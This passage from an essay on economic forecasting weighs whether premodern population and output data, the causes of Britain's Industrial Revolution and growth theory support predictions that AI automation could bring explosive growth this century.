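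The figure for 10,000 BCE matters much less because any error in it is spread over ten thousand years. For early growth to reach 0.073% a year, the starting population would have to be about 117,000 instead of 4 million. So the argument depends mainly on the population estimate for the year 1, which McEvedy and Jones defended by appealing to the shape of the curve.

Roodman tested whether errors in old data would change his forecast. He lowered all the output figures, the oldest by the most, and refitted the model, then did the same with higher figures. *B* ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median date at which the model projects infinite output ranged from 2050 to 2043. But this test moves all the ancient figures in the same direction, and even with the higher figures, growth is faster after the year 1 than before it. The test therefore shows that a general bias in the old figures would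 change his forecast little, but not whether growth was accelerating before 1700.

### Other tests of premodern growth

Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700, so that the Industrial Revolution could not influence the result. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If population rises a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5 means that the growth rate rises tenfold, while −0.2 means that it falls by 60%. The interval includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel used ordinary error terms, without Roodman's treatment of shocks, and gave the result little weight in either direction because the data were so poor, which seems right. The regression doesn't refute accelerating growth, but it shows that the premodern figures give it little support.

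Christiano objected to the regression itself. He argued that short-term noise would swamp the signal and that comparing growth over widely spaced dates would be better. Garfinkel answered that one millennium of fast growth might itself be noise. Christiano's method is probably better for detecting a slow acceleration, but it relies more on a few figures, including the one for the year 1.

Kremer anticipated complaints about bad data and argued that ancient growth rates were so close to zero that the errors in them must also be tiny in absolute terms, probably smaller between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE than between 1600 and 1650. This is a fair point, but the errors do little harm to his regression partly because the ancient data have little influence on it. On a plot of growth against population, all the ancient observations cluster near zero, and the modern ones determine the slope. Birchenall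 found that the hyperbolic pattern was highly sensitive to leaving out modern data. He also got a very good fit from three constant growth rates: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% until 300 years ago and 0.7% since.

Radiocarbon dates provide evidence about past populations that doesn't depend on this chain of copied estimates. Archaeologists count the dated remains from each period in a region and treat more remains as a sign of more people. Garfinkel gathered several of these series and found that they often showed isolated bursts of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, which the original researchers tended to link to the start of intensive farming. He thought the best-grounded datasets were at least weak evidence against a hyperbolic trend. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's essay because it suggested that agriculture, like industry, had brought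 distinct accelerations in different regions.

Christiano was not persuaded, because the bursts came at different times in different places and he had seen similar patterns in simulations of continuous growth with random shocks. He also doubted that the method could track population while people were changing how they lived and what they left behind. Farmers, for example, may leave more datable remains than foragers. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series were almost useless for choosing between the two views.

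Another of Kremer's tests does not need a long time series. Rising seas separated five landmasses around 10,000 BCE. In 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by area, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, whose people had died out. If size made no difference, the chance of that exact order would be 1 in 120. One objection is that Eurasia also had better crops and animals. Birchenall therefore compared two regions he considers more alike in geography, the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa, and found that Africa had more people but the Americas had more cities. Five landmasses are a small sample, though their histories were largely separate.

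### What detailed records changed in Britain

England is one of the few countries where researchers have replaced the atlas's guesses with much better estimates. The historians Wrigley and Schofield started from the reliable 1841 census and worked backwards through births, deaths and estimated migration to get annual populations from 1541. Guinnane compares the resulting growth rates for England and Wales with those in the atlas.

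| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

Both sets of figures imply total growth of about 40% over the 150 years, but in the atlas growth gradually slows, while in the reconstruction it stops for half a century and then resumes. A forecaster who needed only the long-run average could use either, but the atlas would badly mislead anyone asking whether growth sped up before the Industrial Revolution, even for one of the best-documented countries in the world.

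Economic historians have revised British output just as heavily. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that it grew about 2.1% a year between 1780 and 1801 and 3.1% between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut these rates to about 1.4% and 1.9%, largely by giving less weight to cotton and other fast-growing industries. At the revised rates, output grew about 2.4-fold over those five decades, rather than 3.8-fold. For any given level of output in 1831, the revised rates imply an economy in 1780 about 60% larger than the older rates do.

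Stephen Broadberry and colleagues extended the reconstruction back to 1270. They found that English income per head grew by about 0.2% a year up to 1700, mostly in bursts after the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century, and that British income per head grew by about 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1870. At the earlier rate, income per head more than doubled between 1270 and 1700. The British take-off therefore looks more gradual than it did in 1962, though growth still sped up. These figures cover only one country, so they can't show whether growth was accelerating worldwide.

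### How much weight the trend can bear

A trend deserves only as much weight as its independent data points support. Roodman gives the most ancient observations about a third as much weight as modern ones, which allows for their larger errors but not for figures calculated from other figures in the series. If one figure comes from another by formula, the two should count as one. By that standard, the world series up to 1500 contains little more than rough population estimates, not actual counts, for 10,000 BCE and the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

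The years since 1500 are better documented, and Christiano argues that they should also count for more. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, evidence should be measured in doublings rather than years. In Roodman's series, output doubles about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and eight times since, so about half the evidence comes from the last five centuries, when growth clearly accelerated. Garfinkel replies that a one-off transition lasting a few hundred years would produce much the same pattern, and that many population figures between 1500 and 1800 are still guesses. Garfinkel's argument is stronger, because a single great acceleration during those eight doublings cannot show that accelerations recur.

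Discarding the bad numbers doesn't establish steady growth, because it removes evidence both for and against acceleration. Christiano notes that the apparently slow growth between the years 1 and 1500 was one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still considers accelerating growth a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the past. He adds that even if it doesn't fit, extrapolating from separate growth modes would probably give a good chance of explosive growth this century.

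No plausible error could overturn the finding that the world economy has grown far faster since 1820 than it did before 1500. The exponent, *B*, is much less certain. Roodman's standard error of 0.05 is much too small because it is calculated as if 36 figures were 36 separate observations. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 is a more realistic measure of the uncertainty in *B* when it is estimated from premodern data, but even that range is probably too narrow, since his regression also counts copied figures as separate observations.

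## What the Industrial Revolution shows when studied as an episode

World output figures before 1700 are too rough to show whether growth was already speeding up. Eighteenth-century Britain left better evidence, such as account books, fuel prices and patents, which historians use to study why growth took off there. If they could identify the cause, a forecaster could check whether anything like it is at work today.

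### How a single case can support a causal claim

Social scientists call this kind of detective work process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four ways a piece of evidence can test an explanation, and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Simpson carried a possible weapon, which keeps him a suspect but doesn't establish his guilt. A smoking-gun test strongly confirms a hypothesis that passes and only slightly weakens one that fails. The drugged curry that put the stable boy to sleep came from Straker's own household, so the plot must have started there. A straw-in-the-wind test, such as the bill for an expensive dress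 in Straker's pocket, shifts suspicion only slightly. A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Such tests are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can have the same effect.

The tests differ in their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

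| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

If someone initially gives a hypothesis a 50% probability, passing the hoop test raises that probability only to 61%, while failing it cuts the probability to 11%. Passing the smoking-gun test raises it to 95%, while failing lowers it only to 45%.

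In real cases, investigators draw the probabilities from their own background knowledge, so they can disagree about what the evidence shows. Suppose Simpson, a murder suspect, is timid. If timid men never commit savage murders, he fails a hoop test, which rules him out. If they only commit them less often, his timidity is a straw in the wind, which weakens the case against him but doesn't settle it. Historians of the Industrial Revolution face the same problem with much weaker background knowledge, since nobody has seen a second one start from scratch.

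### Allen's explanation

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, argues that eighteenth-century Britain had remarkably high wages and remarkably cheap energy, and that its famous inventions were a response to both. His article for VoxEU gives the steps:

1. After 1500, English woollen cloth outcompeted cloth from Italy and the Low Countries. Colonies, the navy and protectionist shipping laws later added trade with America and India. London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700.
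2. London's growth made firewood scarce. By the late sixteenth century wood cost twice as much as coal for the same heat, so Londoners built houses with chimneys suited to coal, and it began to pay to ship coal down the coast from Northumberland.
3. Cities and manufacturers needed workers, which kept wages high. Labourers in most of Europe and Asia had sunk to bare subsistence by the eighteenth century, while those in London and Amsterdam could afford beef, beer and imported tea.
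4. With labour expensive and coal cheap, it paid to use machines that saved labour and burned coal. It therefore also paid to invent them.
5. Making the machines work took long and costly development, which investors financed and patents rewarded. High wages also helped parents pay for schooling and apprenticeships, so skilled workers were available. Engineers then kept improving the machines. Steam engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only 2 pounds by the mid-nineteenth, by which time they paid even in countries where coal was expensive.

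The price differences were large. According to CORE Econ's *Application*, a labourer's daily wage in the early 1700s bought almost 5 million British thermal units of heat in Newcastle, between 1.5 and 2 million in London and Amsterdam, and less than 1 million in Paris.

Allen's best evidence comes from French attempts to copy the machines. In the 1780s the French government sponsored an English-style ironworks in Burgundy. It had adequate raw materials, plenty of capital and experienced English engineers, but it failed commercially because coal cost too much. This is nearly conclusive evidence that fuel prices mattered in ironmaking, since lack of skill can't explain the failure. But it concerns where an existing technology was profitable, and Allen also needs to explain why people invented it.

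### Did high wages lead to the spinning jenny?

The spinning jenny is the machine historians have studied most closely to test whether high wages led to mechanization. James Hargreaves perfected this hand-powered machine, which spun several threads at once, in the late 1760s. By the late 1780s England had over 20,000 jennies and France had 900. Allen calculated that around 1780 a jenny returned 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and −5.2% in India, and assumed that buyers would want at least 15%.

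If high wages explain the difference, the jenny should become unprofitable when French wages replace English ones in the calculation. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, made this substitution and found that the jenny was still profitable if it cost what it did in England. At the French price, it would have been unprofitable even with English wages. So on Allen's own figures, the cost of the machine kept the jenny out of France. Crafts also found that a jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, more than a century before anyone invented one. The figures are also sensitive to assumptions about use. If French spinners had used their jennies for half of each day on 300 days a year, rather than 40% of the day on 250 days, the return in France would have been 18%.

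Allen later added an argument about timing, based on a wage series in which spinners' daily earnings jumped to 12 pence in the early 1770s, around the time of the great spinning inventions. Such a jump would have been strong evidence for his argument. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Humphries and Schneider checked the series against more than 2,500 observations of spinners' earnings, many from account books. They found that wages did not surge in the mid-eighteenth century and that most spinners produced less than half a pound of yarn a day, whereas Allen's calculations assumed a pound for full-time work. Allen has since dropped the 12-pence figure, which probably rested on one remark by the travel writer Arthur Young. Without it, his series is flat from 1750 to 1779, as Humphries and Schneider point out in *Losing the Thread*.

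Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that the account books don't record hours. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time, so a full-time wage of 8 pence implies typical earnings of 3.2 pence, about what the new data show after 1730. He also objected that many of the output records came from spinning schools and charities, whose workers were there because they were unskilled or poor. Both sides draw on an 1823 footnote that gives costs for spinning cotton in 1760. Allen divides the cost per pound by a servant's daily wage to get 1.09 days per pound. Humphries and Schneider use the number of workers and the length of the job to get about 1.75 days per pound (0.57 pounds a day).

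Humphries and Schneider's best answer on hours is that merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so a merchant who wanted cheaper yarn would care about that rate and not about how long the spinner took. Hours would still matter if the spinner bought the jenny herself, as Allen's calculation assumes. Humphries and Schneider's 2,187 piece rates show no significant trend over time and no boom around 1760. These rates are a fair test of the claim that rising pay prompted the invention, and they contradict it. English spinning may still have been expensive by French standards, but to show that, Allen would need records of what French spinners were actually paid.

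### Useful knowledge and skilled craftsmen

The spinning jenny would have been profitable for a century before it was invented, so something other than wages must have held it back. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks it was a lack of what he calls useful knowledge. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, this combines propositional knowledge of why things work with prescriptive knowledge of how to make them work. In Mokyr's account, the Enlightenment encouraged people to experiment on practical problems and share the results. It also improved institutions by discouraging special privileges and favouring competitive markets. Britain gained the most because it had the craftsmen to turn ideas into working machines.

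Mokyr objects that firms try to cut every cost, not just the cost of whatever is expensive. He cites a study of patents which found that only 21% of inventions aimed to save labour, even at the end of the eighteenth century. He also thinks prices can steer inventors towards one kind of machine but can't explain why there was so much invention. Allen in turn studied the lives of 79 inventors. About half had links to Enlightenment science, but those links were common in steam power and uncommon in textiles and metals, which had a much bigger economic effect.

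Crafts points out that Mokyr's theory depends at least as much on anonymous craftsmen who made thousands of small improvements as on famous inventors. Allen's count therefore doesn't damage the theory, but the theory is also difficult to test, because craftsmen who left no names are very hard to study.

Comparisons within England are more informative. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) examines which English counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in places that started with low wages and strong mechanical skills, while literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. According to *The Last Crusade*, the reasoning is that when transport improves, regions with poor soil can buy food from elsewhere, so their farm workers move into manufacturing. Skilled artisans gather in the same regions because their skills are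 worth more where there are plenty of workers to employ alongside them.

This fits poorly with Allen's theory, although every English county may have had high wages by French standards, which a comparison between counties can't test. It only partly supports Mokyr, who co-wrote the study. It supports the part of his theory about craftsmen, which *The Wheels of Change* (2022) also emphasizes in its study of wrights, who were highly skilled mechanical craftsmen. It gives much less support to the part about Enlightenment ideas, which one might expect to have spread faster among people who could read.

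Crafts suspects that the two explanations may be complementary. Allen accepts that the supply of inventors may explain why the Industrial Revolution happened around 1800 and not 1400, and Mokyr accepts that inventors wanted to make money. Skills probably matter more for explaining textiles, and fuel prices more for explaining iron.

### Garfinkel's case for a phase change

Garfinkel thinks the way economies grow changed around the Industrial Revolution, whichever historian is right about the cause. In a long comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he explains why he prefers this phase-change account to one in which growth accelerated continuously.

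Farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could power only machinery beside it. Goods and news moved no faster than wind and animals could carry them, and the limited supply of fertile land held back farm output. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree, and many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist. Organised research contributed almost nothing to growth. Garfinkel's reading suggests that growth in China between about 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and much less from machines. He finds it easy to believe that removing some of these limits let economies grow faster than they could before.

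He also points to how much growth varies between modern states. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and the main difference was institutions. If bad institutions can hold a country back that much today, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea could copy technology from richer countries, as Garfinkel acknowledges in his list of barriers, while eighteenth-century Britain had no richer industrial country to copy. Removing a barrier may therefore speed up growth more in a country that is catching up than in the leading country.

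The Industrial Revolution's location is also hard to reconcile with theories in which a larger population produces faster growth, such as Kremer's. China had about thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, yet historians typically find negligible technological progress there in the same period. Garfinkel adds that most prominent economic historians seem to favour a phase-change explanation, and that economists have built models that produce such a change, for instance when industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough.

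### Christiano's objections and Garfinkel's reply

Christiano thinks the list of differences weakens Garfinkel's argument. If seven things raise the growth rate and each changes at a different time, growth speeds up gradually. A jump requires all seven to change together, and the list gives no reason why they would. Christiano finds a jump more plausible for the start of farming, because that had one obvious cause. Farmed food overtook foraged food, and only farmed food could keep increasing.

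As a rough calculation, suppose seven independent changes were each equally likely to arrive at any point in a thousand years. The chance that all seven fall within some 200-year span is about 1 in 2,700, and for a 400-year span it is about 1 in 50. So if the changes did come close together, they were almost certainly linked.

Christiano's other main objection is that people take the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events. A model with two sudden jumps has more adjustable parameters than one of continuous growth with random shocks, so it needs better evidence. Garfinkel dismisses ancient population figures as guesswork, and Christiano considers the folk sense guesswork of the same kind.

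Christiano also doubts that fossil fuels fit the timing, because growth sped up before coal mattered much and many industries accelerated without it. If earlier conditions had already produced a great acceleration, he would want to forecast that acceleration rather than the later tipping point. He regards China's lag of a few centuries as ordinary noise, and thinks China might well have had its own industrial revolution within another 500 years. If revolutions happen but nobody can say what sets them off, the forecaster can conclude little more than that growth sometimes accelerates and might do so again soon.

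Garfinkel replied that one can know that several things changed together without knowing why. His impression was that they did, within the same few centuries, and that the changes were not independent. He used Allen's account to illustrate how one change could lead to the next. Trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made machines worth developing, and those machines eventually made organised research worth paying for. Coal matters only late in this account, in the nineteenth century, so the account doesn't rely on coal to explain the faster growth before then. On China, he cited estimates that its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per head fell by about a quarter. He attributed its population surge largely to crops from the Americas and wider trade.

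Garfinkel is right that linked causes can produce a jump, and this answers the objection to long lists of causes. But his example depends on wages having led to machines, which is doubtful for the spinning jenny, and he admits that such causal stories are "never all that satisfying". His chain of causes also runs from sixteenth-century trade to nineteenth-century research, which is sudden compared with ten thousand years of farming but gradual for anyone living through it.

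Christiano's suspicion of folklore is also partly justified. Historians rely on much more than world output figures, but Garfinkel concedes that their evidence is far from great and that they disagree on many issues. The accepted picture of a revolution can also change considerably, as it did when revised British figures made the take-off look slower than it had in 1962. Garfinkel concluded that the two views are at least comparably plausible, which seems about right.

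### The limits of one episode

The first industrial revolution happened only once, which makes its causes hard to identify even with better archives. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975) imagines a regression to explain the date of the decisive inventions, with every supposed cause as a variable, which nobody could estimate from one observation. Some features of England that historians list as advantages may even have slowed it down. And if luck played a part, the fact that England industrialized first doesn't prove that it had the better odds. Crafts compares this to a football match in the 1930s, when the small club Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0 and nobody concluded that Walsall would win most games between the two.

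The remedy would be to study near misses, places that had most of the supposed causes but did not industrialise first. Allen's account has difficulty explaining them. Amsterdam had about the same ratio of wages to energy prices as London. On his figures, the jenny looks very profitable in America, but he suggests that the market there was too small. For the steam engine in Belgium, he points to the country's small coal industry. Each explanation is sensible, but a theory that needs a new one for every exception becomes hard to disprove.

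China under the Song dynasty might be the most useful near miss. Garfinkel came across a claim that it made about as much iron and steel around the year 1000 as Europe did in 1700. Its income per head may also have matched England's in 1700, but its growth faded. Anyone explaining Britain's success ought to identify what Song China lacked.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge what else might have happened. Garfinkel reports near-agreement among economic historians that eighteenth-century China was not heading for an industrial revolution, but warns that they already know the outcome. He also thinks that without the Americas, the Industrial Revolution might well have come much later, a possibility that no one could have inferred from British evidence on wages or skills alone.

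Specialists haven't agreed either. *Why did the Industrial Revolution Start in Britain?* (van Neuss, 2015) describes a wide spectrum of theories that scholars still debate heatedly. Forty years earlier, Crafts quoted the historians Alan Milward and S. B. Saul, who found it hard to name any single factor that Britain had and every continental economy lacked. They thought long lists of favourable factors were too tautological to be of much value.

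### What a forecaster can use

The episode gives better evidence about how new technology spreads than about what starts an industrial revolution. France had a working spinning jenny by 1771 and an English-style ironworks in the 1780s, but neither technology spread there at the time. Wide adoption abroad came only after engineers had made the machines cheaper to run, in many cases not until the mid-nineteenth century. *Industrialization* (Crafts 2014) describes a long delay, even in Britain, before steam had any significant effect on productivity. A forecaster who sees a striking new machine should therefore ask what it costs to use and where it is profitable, and not expect a quick effect on national output.

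History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* explains that early industrial growth was also concentrated in a few industries, such as textiles, and largely bypassed services, yet by the mid-nineteenth century Britain accounted for 23% of world industrial production. Someone who followed only national totals would have noticed the change late. Cotton figures would have revealed it earlier, but only to someone who already suspected that cotton mattered.

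Where an industrial revolution starts may be harder to predict than whether one starts at all. Crafts suggested that in 1700 the decisive inventions might have been almost certain to come somewhere by 1800, even if chance decided that they came in England. Mokyr is less sure, and asks whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened at all without Britain. If Crafts is right, a forecaster can make useful predictions about the world without picking the country or the inventor. If Mokyr's doubt is justified, bad luck in a single country could delay an industrial revolution everywhere, and forecasters should be much less confident about dates.

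Someone who believes in a phase change can still expect growth to accelerate again. Garfinkel reasoned that if growth has already jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump are probably better than even, depending on one's starting assumptions. Christiano's conclusion from the historical record was "maybe, maybe not", which he still considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. They disagree more about how to anticipate another acceleration than about whether one could happen. Total output gives little warning of a phase change, so anyone who expects another one should study what limits growth now and whether something is about to remove that limit.

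## Using a causal theory to judge whether a trend will continue

A trend is evidence about the future only while the process that produced it keeps going. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended their superexponential curve for world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed because people had fewer children as they grew richer, which the curve did not account for.

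A causal theory specifies which conditions growth depends on, so it can allow for changes in them. But a theorist can just as easily name a missing condition after the trend has broken.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. He also assumes, following Malthus, that population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when income is below that level.

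Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

output = *A* × *P*^*α*

Here *A* is technology, *P* is population, and *α* is a number below 1, perhaps 2/3 in a farming economy. If technology doubles, income per head doubles at first, but population then grows until income is back where it began. That takes eight times as many people. Technology grows in proportion to population, with *g* standing for each person's inventiveness:

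growth rate of *A* = *g* × *P*

Combining the two equations gives:

growth rate of *P* = *g* × *P* / (1 − *α*)

Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate, so growth is superexponential, with a scale exponent of 1. In Kremer's world data, population growth is about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people.

A small country such as Belgium can use inventions from anywhere, so the theory doesn't imply that large countries outgrow small ones. A fair test needs societies that could not share ideas, so Kremer ranked the isolated landmasses by technology. He also used the theory to calculate how densely populated each would have been in 1500 if all had started in 10,000 BCE with 0.031 people per square kilometre and equally good land. He chose the value of *g* that made the calculated density for the Old World match its actual density.

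| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania. (The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools.) But its population figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate, and the real gap may be wider because his estimate is at the low end of published figures. The model also requires people to be about six times as inventive as his world data imply. So the comparison supports the claim that larger societies innovate faster, but it provides little evidence of how much faster.

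### When output stopped producing people

Kremer's loop depends on higher output leading to population growth. In developed countries, it stopped doing so around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even though incomes were rising, a change called the demographic transition. Since then, growth in output has raised income per person instead of increasing the population.

Kremer's full model includes the demographic transition. Population can grow only so fast, while technology keeps accelerating, so technology eventually grows faster than population and income per person rises. Above some level of income, parents have fewer children, perhaps because their time has become more valuable or because they want to educate each child for longer. Kremer's fitted line implies that population growth would rise from 1.6% a year in the 1960s to 2.3% in the 1980s, but in his data it fell from 2.0% to 1.8%.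 Charles Jones built a related model that matches thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise.

Income per head in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year since around 1880. If the loop broke then, one might expect that growth to have faded, so the theory needs something more to explain why it continued.

### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

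The usual addition is semi-endogenous growth theory. Research drives growth in this theory, but the long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. With *R* for research effort, the equation for technology becomes:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *R* / *A*^(1/*r*)

The constant *r* is called the returns to research. As technology improves, each further 1% gain takes more effort, so growth stays steady only if *R* rises as fast as *A*^(1/*r*). That means:

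long-run growth rate of *A* = *r* × growth rate of *R*

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, once technology has doubled, the next 1% gain takes about nine times as much research. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.3% a year. If research effort then levels off, technology growth drops to about 0.4% a year within fifty years.

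Davidson points out that the leading economies have been devoting a growing share of their resources to research, and that countries such as Japan have joined them. Neither trend can go on forever, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. The theory therefore predicts that growth in income per head will slow this century. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) likewise finds that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving more or doing more research mainly raises the level of output. In that model, growth may also move in cycles, in which ideas become so hard to find that innovation collapses and knowledge declines, which makes innovation easier again.

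Davidson favors semi-endogenous growth theory partly because its rivals struggle to explain steady growth. In many of them, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. A slightly higher value makes growth accelerate toward infinite output, and a slightly lower one makes growth die out. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to semi-endogenous models being the explanation of recent growth, and about 20% to some mechanism keeping growth exponential until 2100.

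### Davidson's case for returning to the curve

Davidson doesn't trust Roodman's hyperbolic curve by default, because it represents an economy in which more output leads to more of every input, including people. That hasn't been true of rich countries for about 140 years, and the curve fits them badly over that period. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per head, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction.

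AI could change this. If machines could do any job a person can do, and more cheaply, output could be invested in more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output. Higher output would then increase the workforce again, as it did when it led to more people. By default, Davidson expects that growth would start accelerating again.

Davidson would not adopt Roodman's dates as they stand. He built an alternative model that starts from recent growth of about 3.5% a year instead of the 7% that Roodman's model predicts. It lists how the growth rate changed each time past output rose by 60%, and draws future changes at random from that list, favouring recent ones. In this model, the median date at which growth passes 30% a year is 2093, compared with 2043 in Roodman's, with a 10% chance of reaching that rate by 2036 and a 15% chance of never reaching it. Davidson would trust something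 between the two models if AI can replace workers, and expects growth to slow if it can't.

His 2021 report puts the probability of growth above 30% a year by 2100 at more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the chance that it then causes explosive growth (more than a third). Elsewhere he puts the overall probability at about 30%, which is consistent with "more than 10%" but much higher than that phrase suggests.

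Economists surveyed in 2018 were much more sceptical. On average, they forecast that world income per head would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them put the chance of average growth above 6% at less than 10%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI.

Davidson's probability for the arrival of AI now looks too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every economically valuable task, ranging from 2027 to 2047. If such AI has, say, an 80% chance of arriving in time, his one-in-three chance of explosive growth given its arrival implies an overall chance of about 27%. His estimate of AI's effect on growth now matters much more than his estimate of when AI will arrive.

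### Erdil and Besiroglu's argument

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a simple condition for acceleration. Let *d* measure the returns to scale on all the inputs that investment can increase. If doubling those inputs doubles output with technology unchanged, *d* is 1. Growth accelerates if:

*r* + *d* > 1

The table applies this condition to four economies, with *r* at 0.32 throughout and labour earning 70% of income in the modern one.

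| Economy | Inputs that grow with output | *d* | *r* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land earns a third of income | people and tools | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Farming, land earns a tenth of income | people and tools | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Modern | machines and buildings | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| AI can do all work | machines, buildings and AI workers | 1.00 | 1.32 |

AI labour takes the modern economy from well below the threshold to well above it. Growth would still accelerate even if land, energy or other scarce inputs cut *d* to 0.7, though more gently than on Roodman's curve. With *d* at 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies a scale exponent of about 0.24, less than half Roodman's 0.55.

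The speed of growth may therefore depend more on the cost of AI workers, the subject of their second argument. Here they suppose that technology stops improving and growth comes only from building more machines and AI workers. From a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs, they put the cost of an AI equivalent to one worker at about $15,000. If the economy invests a fifth of its output, it then grows by about 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times as much computation as estimated, growth is only about 6%. These figures exclude the cost of robots and depend on equipment wearing out slowly. If equipment wears out at 30% a year, the economy has to invest about 40% of its output to keep growing at 30%.

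Erdil and Besiroglu then go through nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They give five of them a probability of 10–33%:

- Regulation could limit the training or use of AI. They reply that the economic and military incentives are enormous, and that Britain failed to keep its industrial machines from spreading abroad despite bans on exporting them and on skilled workers emigrating. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that it welcomed at home. A government that keeps AI out of its own hospitals has an easier job.
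- Land, energy or capital could run short. Humanity uses only about a thousandth of the solar energy reaching Earth and has built on less than 2% of habitable land, so there is room for output to grow at least a hundredfold. A separate calculation from past growth gives a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. It relies on a single earlier bottleneck, population growth, and they sensibly give it limited weight.
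- Automation could take many decades, especially for physical work. They consider this one of the more compelling objections, but doubt that the delay would exceed 40 years.
- AI systems could be too unreliable to use without human supervision.
- Official statistics could fail to record the growth.

The other four objections, which get 1–10% each, are that research turns out harder than expected, that people insist on human service, that earlier technologies did not accelerate growth, and that physical limits intervene. Diminishing returns to research get a low figure because the argument from cheap AI workers does not depend on research. Bottlenecks between tasks underlie several of the nine objections, since a few essential jobs that only people can do could hold back everything else.

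Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all work arrives, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. But if the objections are independent, the midpoints of their estimates for each one give only about a 24% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. They go higher because they expect the objections to be correlated. If machine intelligence turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible, but it roughly doubles the estimate, and there is no historical case to check it against.

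### Recent work on AI that improves AI

Much of the work since 2025 concerns a smaller loop, in which AI improves itself by doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds even better systems. If the amount of computing hardware is fixed, *d* is zero and the returns to research have to exceed 1 on their own. The whole-economy figure of 0.32 is far below that. But Davidson cites estimates for computer hardware and machine-learning software that correspond to returns of about 5 and 7, so AI might accelerate its own progress even if research elsewhere continued to get harder.

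*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on software as suggestive but inconclusive. It also reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI. Limits on data and on computing power for experiments may slow the feedback loop, no matter how quickly AI systems do the research.

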